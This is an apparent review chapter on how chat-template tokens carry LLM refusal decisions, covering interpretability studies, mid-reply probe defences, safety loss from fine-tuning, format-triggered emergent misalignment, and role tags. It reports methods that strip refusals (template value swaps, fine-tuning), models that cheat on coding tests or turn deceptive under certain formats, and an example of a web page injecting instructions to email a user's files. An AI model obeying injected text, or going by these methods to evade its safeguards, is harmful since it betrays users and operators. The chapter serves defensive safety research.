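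In Llama 3's format, five tokens separate the Python question from the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break.

The template's tokens never change, so their vectors contain no information about the request when they enter the first layer. If the vectors later differ between the Python question and a harmful request, the difference must have come from attention to earlier text. The tokens have little content of their own to represent, so their vectors have room for a summary of the whole request.

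Training can then teach the model to use the summary to decide whether to refuse. Refusal training mostly affects the first word of the reply, which the model predicts from the last template position. Each training example adjusts the weights that produced the vector there. Because the template tokens appear in every example, a link from them to a refusal can carry over from a request about fraud to one about weapons, whereas a link from a particular word helps only with requests that contain it.

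The architecture does not require refusal to depend on the template's tokens. The last position can also attend directly to the words of the request, and a model could learn to refuse based on those words. Only experiments can show which of these a trained model relies on.

### Swapping what the template tokens carry

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that safety-trained models rely too heavily on the post-instruction tokens when they judge a request. The researchers call this template-anchored safety alignment. They studied six chat models with two to nine billion weights: Llama-2-7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens, so that every position in one had a counterpart in the other.

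They first measured attention. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $\alpha_R$ be the average share of attention that the final position pays to region $R$ of the text, either the request or the template tokens after it. The shift is

$$\delta_R(\ell,h) = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}(\ell,h) - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}(\ell,h)$$

Across the six models, large shifts in attention towards the template were more common than large shifts away from it, while for the request, large shifts away were more common. One attention head in Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" when the request was harmless and to the template's "assistant" when the request was harmful.

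The averages vary more between models. In Llama 3 8B, the request's share of attention fell by 0.05 and the template's rose by 0.045. In Llama-2-7B, the request's share fell by 0.178, but the template's rose by only 0.025, and almost all the rest went to the first token of the text. Leong and colleagues suggest that heads attend to this token when they find no relevant information elsewhere. If so, many heads in Llama 2 stop attending to the request without shifting their attention to the template.

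Attention alone doesn't reveal how much the collected information matters, so the researchers also intervened. Information about a request can reach the final position directly from the request's own tokens, or through the earlier template tokens, which have already absorbed some of it. The researchers gave the model a harmful request and replaced the values (the content that a head copies from a position) in one region with those from the harmless partner. They left the other region unchanged. To score the result, they used a direction in the last layer that told harmful and harmless requests apart with 98.7% accuracy. If $m$ is the score along this direction, $x^-$ the harmful request and $x^+$ its harmless partner, the effect of a swap in region $R$ is

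$$E_R = \frac{m(x^- \mid v_R \leftarrow v_R^+) - m(x^-)}{m(x^+) - m(x^-)}$$

where $v_R$ stands for the values in that region. An effect of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and 1 means that the final state scored like that of the harmless request.

Swapping the template's values in a few heads had a large effect. Swapping the request's values had a much smaller effect, and in most models it stayed well behind even as the researchers included more heads. The models still use the request, but the relevant information had evidently moved from it to the template tokens before reaching the final position. The template tokens therefore still held information from the harmful version when the researchers swapped only the request's values. A further experiment traced this information to the middle layers, at template positions before the last.

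When the researchers replaced the values at the template tokens with those from a harmless request while the models were writing replies, compliance with harmful requests rose about as much as under specialised attacks, or more. The swap requires access to the model's internals. It probably also carried over content from the harmless request, since one reply from Llama 3 8B opened with "A simple math problem!" before turning to the actual request.

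Tokens outside the official template may also play this role. In a case study of Gemma 2 2B, Leong and colleagues used a pair of requests that ended in a quotation mark, and the model's state at that mark also strongly affected the refusal score. They cite earlier evidence that language models store information at punctuation and other tokens with little meaning. One pair of requests is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that a token's position and lack of content matter as well as the template's wording. They don't claim that every safety-trained model depends on its template in this way.

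### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The score in these experiments may not distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets of requests could reflect either or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

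They compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template. Both come late enough to reflect the whole request. At each position they averaged the internal states for harmful requests that the model refused, giving $\mu_{\text{HR}}$, and for harmless requests that it answered, giving $\mu_{\text{LA}}$. They then checked which average each mistake lay closer to. One of their measures was

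$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{HR}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{LA}})$$

where $h$ is the internal state and $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors align. The mistakes changed sides between the two positions:

| Mistake | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

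At the request's last token, requests clustered by harmfulness, while at the template's last token they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Among the neighbouring tokens the researchers checked, the request's last token was the only one where both wrongly refused harmless requests and wrongly accepted harmful ones clustered by harmfulness in every model.

Zhao and colleagues raise a simpler possible explanation for the grouping at the template. Both positions may encode harmfulness, and by the end of the template the model may have misjudged the requests it goes on to handle wrongly. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the request's last token by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In Llama 2, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.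 Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

The researchers then needed a task in which the two directions would have different effects, so after each request they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No".

| Request | Normal reply | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
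| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Changing the harmfulness direction reversed the model's stated judgement, and adding the refusal direction produced "No", both times. If the refusal direction made the model judge a request as more harmful, the answer for a harmful request should have stayed "Certainly", so the direction must have a different effect.

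In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is a proper answer to this question, not a refusal. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by bringing out words that express refusal in context. Without the instruction to choose between two words, steered models sometimes declined and sometimes answered with something like "No". The harmless case is also weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, since "No" is both the correct answer and the word that the refusal direction favours. The experiment makes a good case that the two directions differ, but it leaves open whether the refusal direction represents declining to help or mainly the words that usually begin a refusal, as Labunets's experiments with different refusal openings would also suggest.

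Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, arrived at a similar division by another method. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal state $z$ as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z = \sum_k f_k(z)\,v_k + b + \epsilon$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $f_k(z)$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. The researchers found features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harm. They treated the features common to all seven categories (7 in Gemma 2 2B and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B) as refusal features, and the category-specific ones as harm features.

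The refusal features were most active on the template tokens at the end of the input. Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activity there by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a random set with a hundred times as many features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. These results support the idea that the model first detects harmful content and then activates refusal at the template. The two steps are not completely separate, because some harm features in Gemma also seemed to act at the final template tokens.

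If the two signals are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal. In tests on Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple the two signals in both the prompt and the reply.

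### What deleting the template shows

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* starts from the observation that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens are missing. The obvious interpretation is that refusal forms at these tokens.

However, deleting template tokens also makes the input unfamiliar, so the model may behave more like its base version and continue the text. Refusals would then drop even if the decision to refuse had never depended on those positions. Both effects could occur together, and a lower refusal rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

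The swaps by Leong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving every token in place, so the model still reads a normally formatted prompt. The resulting mixture of internal states is unnatural, as the stray remark about mathematics shows, but swapping values at the request also creates a mixture, and it had much less effect. This difference supports the view that information in the template tokens matters for refusal, but it doesn't show how much of the drop after deletion comes from losing that information.

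Other experiments could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers could replace the post-instruction tokens with the same number of neutral tokens, or delete an equally familiar part of the template from before the request. Deleting the earlier part disrupts the format but keeps every position where the model could encode a decision about the request. If refusal falls just as much, the unfamiliar format is the more likely cause. Researchers should also measure how well the model answers harmless questions under each change, because a general loss of chat behaviour would also suggest that the unfamiliar format is responsible.

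A further test would delete the post-instruction tokens and restore the internal state that the last of them normally holds, placing it at the new final position. If refusals returned, the missing state was important. However, artificially adding a refusal signal can make a model refuse almost anything, so the test should also be run on harmless requests, with each request's own state restored. Another test would train otherwise identical models on refusals, using one fixed template for some and many different templates for others. If varied templates made refusal survive the deletion, the dependence would come from training on too narrow a format.

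### Extending refusal into the reply

A decision made before the first word does little once a harmful reply is under way. Leong and colleagues tried to detach refusal from the template by using the signal found there throughout the reply. They took a harmfulness direction $d$ from a template position and compared it with the internal state $x_i$ at each token of the reply:

$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + \alpha d & \text{if } x_i \cdot d > \lambda \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

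When the state exceeds the threshold $\lambda$, the method adds the direction with strength $\alpha$, which tends to trigger a refusal. Directions from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B detected harmful replies well, although the researchers derived them only from prompts. The next table gives attack success rates before and after the change.

| Model | Type of attack | Unchanged | With refusal detached |
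|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Rewritten request | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed role-play prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rewritten request | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but the researchers chose the layer, position and threshold using replies obtained with the last two types of attack, so the method could perform worse on an unrelated attack. The table also does not show how often the method would interrupt harmless replies. Leong and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept because it does not change the weights, and so does not remove the learned dependence on the template.

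*Any-Depth Alignment* uses that dependence instead. Its method reinserts the assistant header partway through a reply, which returns the model to the point where it was trained to refuse. The context now also includes part of the model's answer, which may reveal a harmful intention that the request disguised.

The simpler version needs no training. At regular intervals, software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues. The second version adds the header without generating any text, and a linear probe classifies the model's internal state at a header token to determine whether the reply should stop.

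The researchers trained this probe on 30,000 conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. For every model family they tested, it classified new samples with more than 99.5% accuracy. Probes on the most recent token of the reply did consistently worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, any special token from the header worked much better than a line break, and the word "assistant" alone often worked best. The template's wording seems to matter here, unlike in the quotation-mark example.

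To test the defence, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a harmful reply and checked whether the model or the added safeguard stopped it. These results are for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of harmful text, on four sets of requests. The last column covers XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, like "kill" in the Python question.

| Defence | Harmful replies stopped | Harmless questions refused or flagged |
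|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training to refuse partway through a reply | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Header, then up to 20 tokens | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header, then probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |

The figures in the last column are not fully comparable because the first two rows count the model's refusals, while the others count only flags raised by the added check. A deployed system would also have the model's own false refusals. Granite Guardian, another separate classifier, came closer to the probe's performance and stopped 95.6–99.6% of the harmful replies.

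The version without a probe works only as well as the model's own refusal training. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text, compared with under 25% after just 100 tokens without it. It did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, though the probe still stopped nearly everything on that model. The probe also reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Gemma 2 9B from over 50% to 2%.

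The probe also remained effective after further training. It still stopped over 99% of harmful replies after a thousand steps of ordinary instruction-tuning, and about 90% after training on harmful examples. By contrast, the Gemma version trained to refuse mid-reply initially refused 90% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but only 10% of the time after fifty steps of ordinary instruction-tuning.

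That last result is compatible with the finding that the template's last token encodes refusal, although that finding seems to imply that a probe at the header should detect little once the model no longer refuses. Zhao and colleagues examined which difference dominates the internal states at the end of the prompt, whereas a trained probe can detect a weaker signal. This probe also benefits from the reply so far.

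A second assistant header in the middle of a reply is unusual, yet it makes refusal more likely. Unfamiliar formatting therefore doesn't always weaken refusal, and the presence of tokens associated with refusal seems to matter.

Each probe check took about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 megabytes of memory on a model with eight billion weights, regardless of the reply's length. A separate safety model of the same size needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a reply of 10,000 tokens. The probe uses less time and memory because it reuses computations the model has already done. But some harmful text can reach the user before the next check, and the probe requires access to internal states, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Anyone who runs an open model can also remove the safeguard.

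### Values taught during pretraining

Models normally learn what should follow an assistant marker in post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced such a marker during pretraining. They inserted short first-person comments at random points in 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the pretraining documents, some harmful and some benign. In each comment, a fictional character assesses the preceding text according to a constitution, a written set of values. A special assistant token precedes every comment. Training excluded this token from the loss, so the model learned what should follow it but not when to produce it.

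The training text for these models therefore contains an assistant marker in the middle of many kinds of text, not only after a user's request. The models in the main experiment had three billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. All versions then received the same post-training. The versions trained with comments resisted attacks better than those without. Comments throughout pretraining improved adherence to the constitution more than comments added only near the end, but the late comments improved resistance to attacks at least as much. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character from pretraining, so the values learned in pretraining still had to be linked to the chat assistant.

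Such models can help test whether values taught in pretraining survive without the chat template. Values that persist can't depend entirely on the template. If the values disappear, the reason is less certain, because the model learned them after an assistant marker, which is removed along with the template. Keeping the marker and removing the rest of the template would help distinguish dependence on that token from dependence on the whole chat format.

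## How the template used in later training changes safety

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task also requires a template. If developers use the model's own chat template, every example shows a helpful answer right after the tokens on which refusal seems to depend. Even harmless examples can then weaken refusal, and the choice of template affects how much.

### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

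Many operators begin each conversation with a safety prompt, a system message that tells the model to be helpful but avoid harm. It would seem sensible to include this prompt in fine-tuning, because models usually work best on inputs that resemble their training examples. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that leaving it out was safer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and then gave it 400 direct harmful requests. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs:

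| Fine-tuning | Tested without safety prompt | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| With safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and testing gave the worst result, worse than never using one. Leaving it out of training and adding it at deployment, a strategy Lyu and colleagues call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", kept the rate near 1%. The model was slightly less accurate with this strategy, solving 30.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33.5% when the prompt was present in both training and testing.

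The reasoning is that fine-tuning changes a model most on inputs formatted like its training examples. If every example contains the safety prompt, training teaches the model to simply answer after reading it. If the prompt is left out of training, it keeps more of its original effect when the operator adds it back at deployment. Switching to a different safety prompt at deployment did not undo the damage, so the model may have learned to disregard safety prompts more generally. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the mechanism is quite limited.

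The strategy also helped after training on OpenOrca, a broad set of instructions. The model answered 2.5% of harmful requests, compared with 21.5% when the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing. After training on medical conversations, the difference was small, 1.5% against 3.75%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on mathematics, the rates were 4.5% and 27%. Without a safety prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 27.25% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 22.75% afterwards, so in that model the strategy mainly preserved the effect of the safety prompt.

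Developers can also add examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. With 2,483 such examples, Llama 2's attack success rate on ordinary harmful requests fell to between 0% and 3.5% across all the templates Lyu and colleagues tested. The examples were less effective against 100 harmful requests worded like mathematics problems. The model answered 12% of these when the safety prompt was used in both training and testing, compared with 4% when it was used only in testing (Pure Tuning, Safe Testing).

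The strategy assumes that the training data is harmless. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested it on data that taught bad behaviour, such as code written to pass a visible test without solving the problem, and found that it helped little. Asking for the bad behaviour during training and removing the request at test time worked better. Unrelated instructions in the training prompt worked much worse than this request, which suggests that the prompt's content matters as well as the difference between training and test prompts.

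Latif and colleagues reverse Lyu and colleagues' order, training with a safety prompt and testing without one, because people who run open models may leave it out. Lyu and colleagues wanted to teach a model mathematics while keeping its refusals of harmful requests, whereas Latif and colleagues reward the model for refusing them. The safety prompt makes the model refuse more often during training, which gives them more refusals to reward. With only 30 distinct training prompts, their method made the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B safer when it ran without the safety prompt.

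### What harmless fine-tuning changes inside the model

Fine-tuning could weaken refusal by making a model worse at recognising harmful requests, or by making it refuse fewer of the requests it recognises. To find out which, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained linear probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of these models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. Their measure of separation was

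$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average probe score for each set of requests and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation.

At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned version kept at least 97% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation shrank at the last token of the chat template. The median there was 38% of the original in the 84 versions whose rate of answering harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points, compared with 87% in the rest. Harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, and the ones the model went on to answer moved furthest. The same pattern held in a mixture-of-experts model, where fine-tuning can also cause routing drift.

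This fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness at the request and refusal at the template. Any fine-tuning should cause some change at the template's last token, since the model predicts the first word of its answer there. A probe for an unrelated property, request length, also lost separation at that token, but its losses tracked the loss of refusal much less closely. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the internal states, so the shift might accompany weaker refusal without causing it. On harmful requests from other collections, the separation at the request also fell, to a median of 84% in the versions with weakened refusal.

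The content of the training data also matters. Cao and colleagues trained 21 versions on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and refusal weakened in all of them. Training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, weakened refusal in only one of the eight models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training a model on its own answers to a set of questions did much less damage than training it on human-written answers to the same questions.

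### Distillation with and without the chat template

Cao and colleagues varied the models and the data, but not the template. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, varied the template during distillation, which trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher. Their loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

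The first term trains the student to predict a reference answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The second penalises the student for assigning probabilities that differ from the teacher's.

The students were versions of LLaMA 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 with two to three billion weights. Each already refused many harmful requests and learned from a larger model of the same family. The training data was Dolly, a set of about 11,000 harmless instructions with answers. In one condition the researchers wrapped these in the model's chat template, and in the other they used plain text with headings such as "Instruction" and "Response". They tested every student in chat format. The table gives attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests:

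| Student and test | Before distillation | Non-chat template | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| LLaMA, HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

The rate was higher with the chat template in all six comparisons. The largest gap was Gemma's on SORRY-Bench, where the rate rose by 35.32 points with the chat template and by 3.14 without it. Mixing the formats helped only partly, since Gemma's rate was still 38.94% with half of the examples in chat format. The refusal direction, measured in chat format, also changed more after chat distillation. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.53 and 0.75 in the three students, compared with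 at least 0.97 after non-chat distillation.

A student trained in plain text may have learned less that carries over to chat, since LLaMA's score for useful answers rose from 19.84 to 24.75 without the chat template and to 29.03 with it. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the non-chat LLaMA student scored lower on usefulness than a LLaMA fine-tuned in chat format without a teacher, yet answered more HarmBench requests (29.81% against 22.50%). Their argument depends on the 29.81% figure, which looks unusual. When they repeated the non-chat distillation with two other ways of comparing student and teacher, LLaMA's HarmBench rates were 12.56% and 12.5%, about the same as before distillation.

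Tests in plain text also suggest that some of the protection is limited to chat format. Harmful requests in plain format succeeded more often against the non-chat students than against the original students in five of six comparisons. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 21 points, from 19.92% to 40.99%, compared with a rise of 3 points in chat format. Much of the damage from non-chat training seems to appear in plain format, which the main test did not use. Chat training weakened refusal in both formats, so non-chat training does have an advantage for an operator who can keep every user inside the chat template.

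Some results for ordinary fine-tuning appear to contain errors. The main table lists LLaMA's attack success on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, as 2.98 before and 0.04 after fine-tuning in chat format, which would be a large improvement. The second number is probably a fraction, meaning 4%, in which case safety got slightly worse. Several neighbouring cells for LLaMA and Gemma have the same problem. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate after non-chat fine-tuning is 28.71% in two tables and 17.80% in another. The higher number matches LLaMA's rate after chat fine-tuning, so it may be a copying error.

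### Student and teacher templates

Because the student and the teacher process the text separately, they can use different templates. Budathoki and colleagues tried all four combinations with LLaMA and Gemma and concluded that the student's template is the main driver of the damage. These are the results from the two tests with the largest changes:

| Student's template | Teacher's template | LLaMA, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
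|---|---|---|---|
| Non-chat | Non-chat | 29.81% | 19.18% |
| Non-chat | Chat | 11.44% | 16.90% |
| Chat | Non-chat | 13.44% | 18.33% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.75% | 51.36% |

If the student's template were the main driver, both rows with a chat student should show high rates. Instead, a chat student with a non-chat teacher stayed close to its original rate in both models (12.18% for LLaMA and 16.04% for Gemma). The effect of one template evidently depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Let $y_{st}$ be the rate with student template $s$ and teacher template $t$, where $c$ stands for chat and $n$ for non-chat. The average effect of giving the student the chat template is

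$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{cc} + y_{cn}) - (y_{nc} + y_{nn})\big]$$

and the average effect of matching the two templates is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{cc} + y_{nn}) - (y_{cn} + y_{nc})\big]$$

For LLaMA, the student's template accounts for 6.0 points, the teacher's for 4.0, and matching the two for 22.3. For Gemma, the three effects are nearly equal, at 16.8, 15.4 and 17.7 points, because only the combination of two chat templates did serious damage. Budathoki and colleagues also describe matched chat templates as the primary source of the damage, which fits these numbers better than their claim about the student.

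LLaMA's large matching effect again depends partly on the 29.81% cell. If the usual value is closer to 12.5%, LLaMA behaves like Gemma, and refusal weakens only when both are chat templates. Single cells can vary a lot. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same model on the same data with different random seeds changed the rate of harmful answers by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

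It is unclear why a mismatched teacher would protect the student. Ordinary fine-tuning in chat format, with no teacher, raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.18%. The same training objective makes up half of the loss for a chat student with a non-chat teacher, but that student's rate was only 18.33%. The mismatched probabilities may have kept the student from learning much from the data. Usefulness scores for the mismatched students would help check this, but the comparison does not include them.

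### Repairing a model without knowing the template

A developer who discovers that fine-tuning has damaged a model's refusals can try to restore them. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, studied the case in which the developer does not know which template the damaging examples used. They started with models fine-tuned on a useful skill, such as writing database queries, together with 1,500 harmful examples. Their repair uses two frozen teachers. The original model provides the target probabilities for harmful requests, and the damaged model provides them for ordinary tasks, so that the student keeps its new skill:

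$$q_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if the request is harmful} \\ \pi_{\text{damaged}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if it is an ordinary task} \end{cases}$$

At each position $t$, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between simplified versions of the teacher's and the student's probabilities:

$$\ell_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde q_t \,\|\, \tilde p_t)$$

Here $\tilde q_t$ (teacher) and $\tilde p_t$ (student) keep a separate probability for each of the teacher's most likely tokens and merge all other tokens into one group. In on-policy distillation, the student normally generates the text and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token. The published algorithm applies the loss to the tokens of stored examples and lists no step in which the student generates text.

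After training on harmful examples, the models answered 60% to 65% of harmful requests written in the same template as those examples, whether it was a minimal text template, the model's own chat template or a custom one. Part of the damage was specific to the training template. Llama 2, trained on harmful examples in the minimal template, answered 62.7% of harmful requests in that template but 26.6% in its chat template.

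When the developer repaired the model in chat format, the repair worked well in that format, whichever template the damaging examples had used. Attack success fell to about 2% for Llama 2, 7–11% for Qwen2.5 and 5–6% for Gemma 2, close to the rates of the original models, and the models kept their skill at database queries. Four earlier repair methods tended to leave models that gave harmful answers more often or were worse at database queries.

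A developer also needs to know how often the model answers harmful requests in the template that the damaging examples used. When those examples were in chat format and the repair used the minimal template, the repaired Llama 2 still answered 26.0% of harmful requests in chat format, even with 6,500 repair examples. With fewer examples, the rate was as high as 41.6%. A repair in chat format with the same 6,500 examples lowered the rate to 1.8%, so more data evidently doesn't make up for the wrong template. The main results don't include the hardest case for a developer, in which the damaging examples use a custom template, the repair uses the chat template and the final test uses the custom template again.

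Guo and colleagues also tested repaired models in formats that the repair had not used. After a repair in chat format, Llama 2's attack success rate was 2.4% in chat format but 19.7% in the minimal template. They conclude that a test in a single template overstates safety. But the original Llama 2 answered 18.6% of harmful requests in the minimal template, so in this case the repair had restored almost all of the original behaviour, including its weakness in that template. An older method, which moves some of the weights back towards their original values, left the rate at 42.3% in the minimal template, a clearer example of damage that a test in chat format could underestimate.

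### Misbehaviour tied to the training format

Ordinary tests can miss much more serious problems. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to lie or give dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with harmless ones.

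Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, and only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. The prompt also mentioned code, so the trigger was not purely the format.

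Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has both a general effect and one tied to the context of the training examples. Harmless examples counteract the general effect, but the model can still fit the insecure code by misbehaving only when the input looks like a coding task. They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, which almost eliminated the misbehavior. Its rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

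Researchers at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

Inoculation prompting can create a similar trigger. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to identify as Hitler from 90 training examples that all used an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when asked for their name in that format. An inoculation prompt during training mostly prevented this, but repeating the prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the name back.

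These small fine-tuning experiments measured harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions rather than refusal. In Budathoki and colleagues' plain-text tests, refusal also depended on format, though less strongly.

### Testing the formats that deployment can produce

A developer should therefore test a fine-tuned model in every format that can occur in deployment. For a hosted chat service, these include conversations with and without a system prompt, structured outputs that users can request, such as code or JSON, and the format of the fine-tuning data. The developer of an open model should also test plain text, because anyone running the model can drop the template. The same tests should be run on the original model for comparison. Guo and colleagues' 19.7% rate would look like a failed repair if they had not also measured 18.6% for the original model in the minimal template. Where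 the budget allows, the developer should also repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds. In 4 of the 40 model-dataset combinations that Cao and colleagues tested, the rate of harmful answers rose by ten points or more with some seeds but not with others.

A list of known formats will still miss triggers that nobody thought of. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that such triggers are common because developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each with its own habits of wording and layout. They built a search tool called SURF that combines up to five attributes, such as a topic or a way of phrasing the question, into each test prompt. A judge scores how badly the model's reply fails, from 0 to 100. Each attribute $a$ then receives the weight

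$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j \,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ among the worst failures found so far and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. Attributes with more weight appear more often in the next round of prompts.

When the tool searched for harmless requests that models refuse, all 75 of the final prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were failures, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. One failure was a programming request that contained financial words such as "invoice". Newer versions have replaced all three models. The tool searches for the worst cases, so these results do not show how often users would encounter them. Murray and colleagues did not use it to look for harmful requests that a model answers, but developers can use it to search for any failure they can describe.

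Cao and colleagues' probe takes less compute as a first check because it processes each request once, without generating a reply. It can rank fine-tuned versions of the same model by how much their refusal has weakened. However, it reads the last token of the chat template, so formats without that token still need separate tests.

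## Role tags and the separation of instructions from data

Role tags are especially important for agents that browse the web, which read strangers' text alongside their operators' rules and their users' requests.

### What role tags are for

A role tag should show the model who wrote a piece of text and how much authority it has. Ye and colleagues describe five roles. System text sets the rules, and user text contains requests, which may be hostile. Reasoning text is the model's own thinking, which it should act on, and assistant text is what it has written to the user. Tool text, such as a web page or a program's output, is information the model can use, but it should never follow instructions in that text.

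A user might ask an agent to look up how to kill a Python process, and the agent might open a page that also contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. Researchers call this attack prompt injection, and it works if the model treats that instruction as the user's. When a user tells the model to ignore the operator's safety prompt, refusal likewise depends on the model distinguishing the user's instructions from the operator's.

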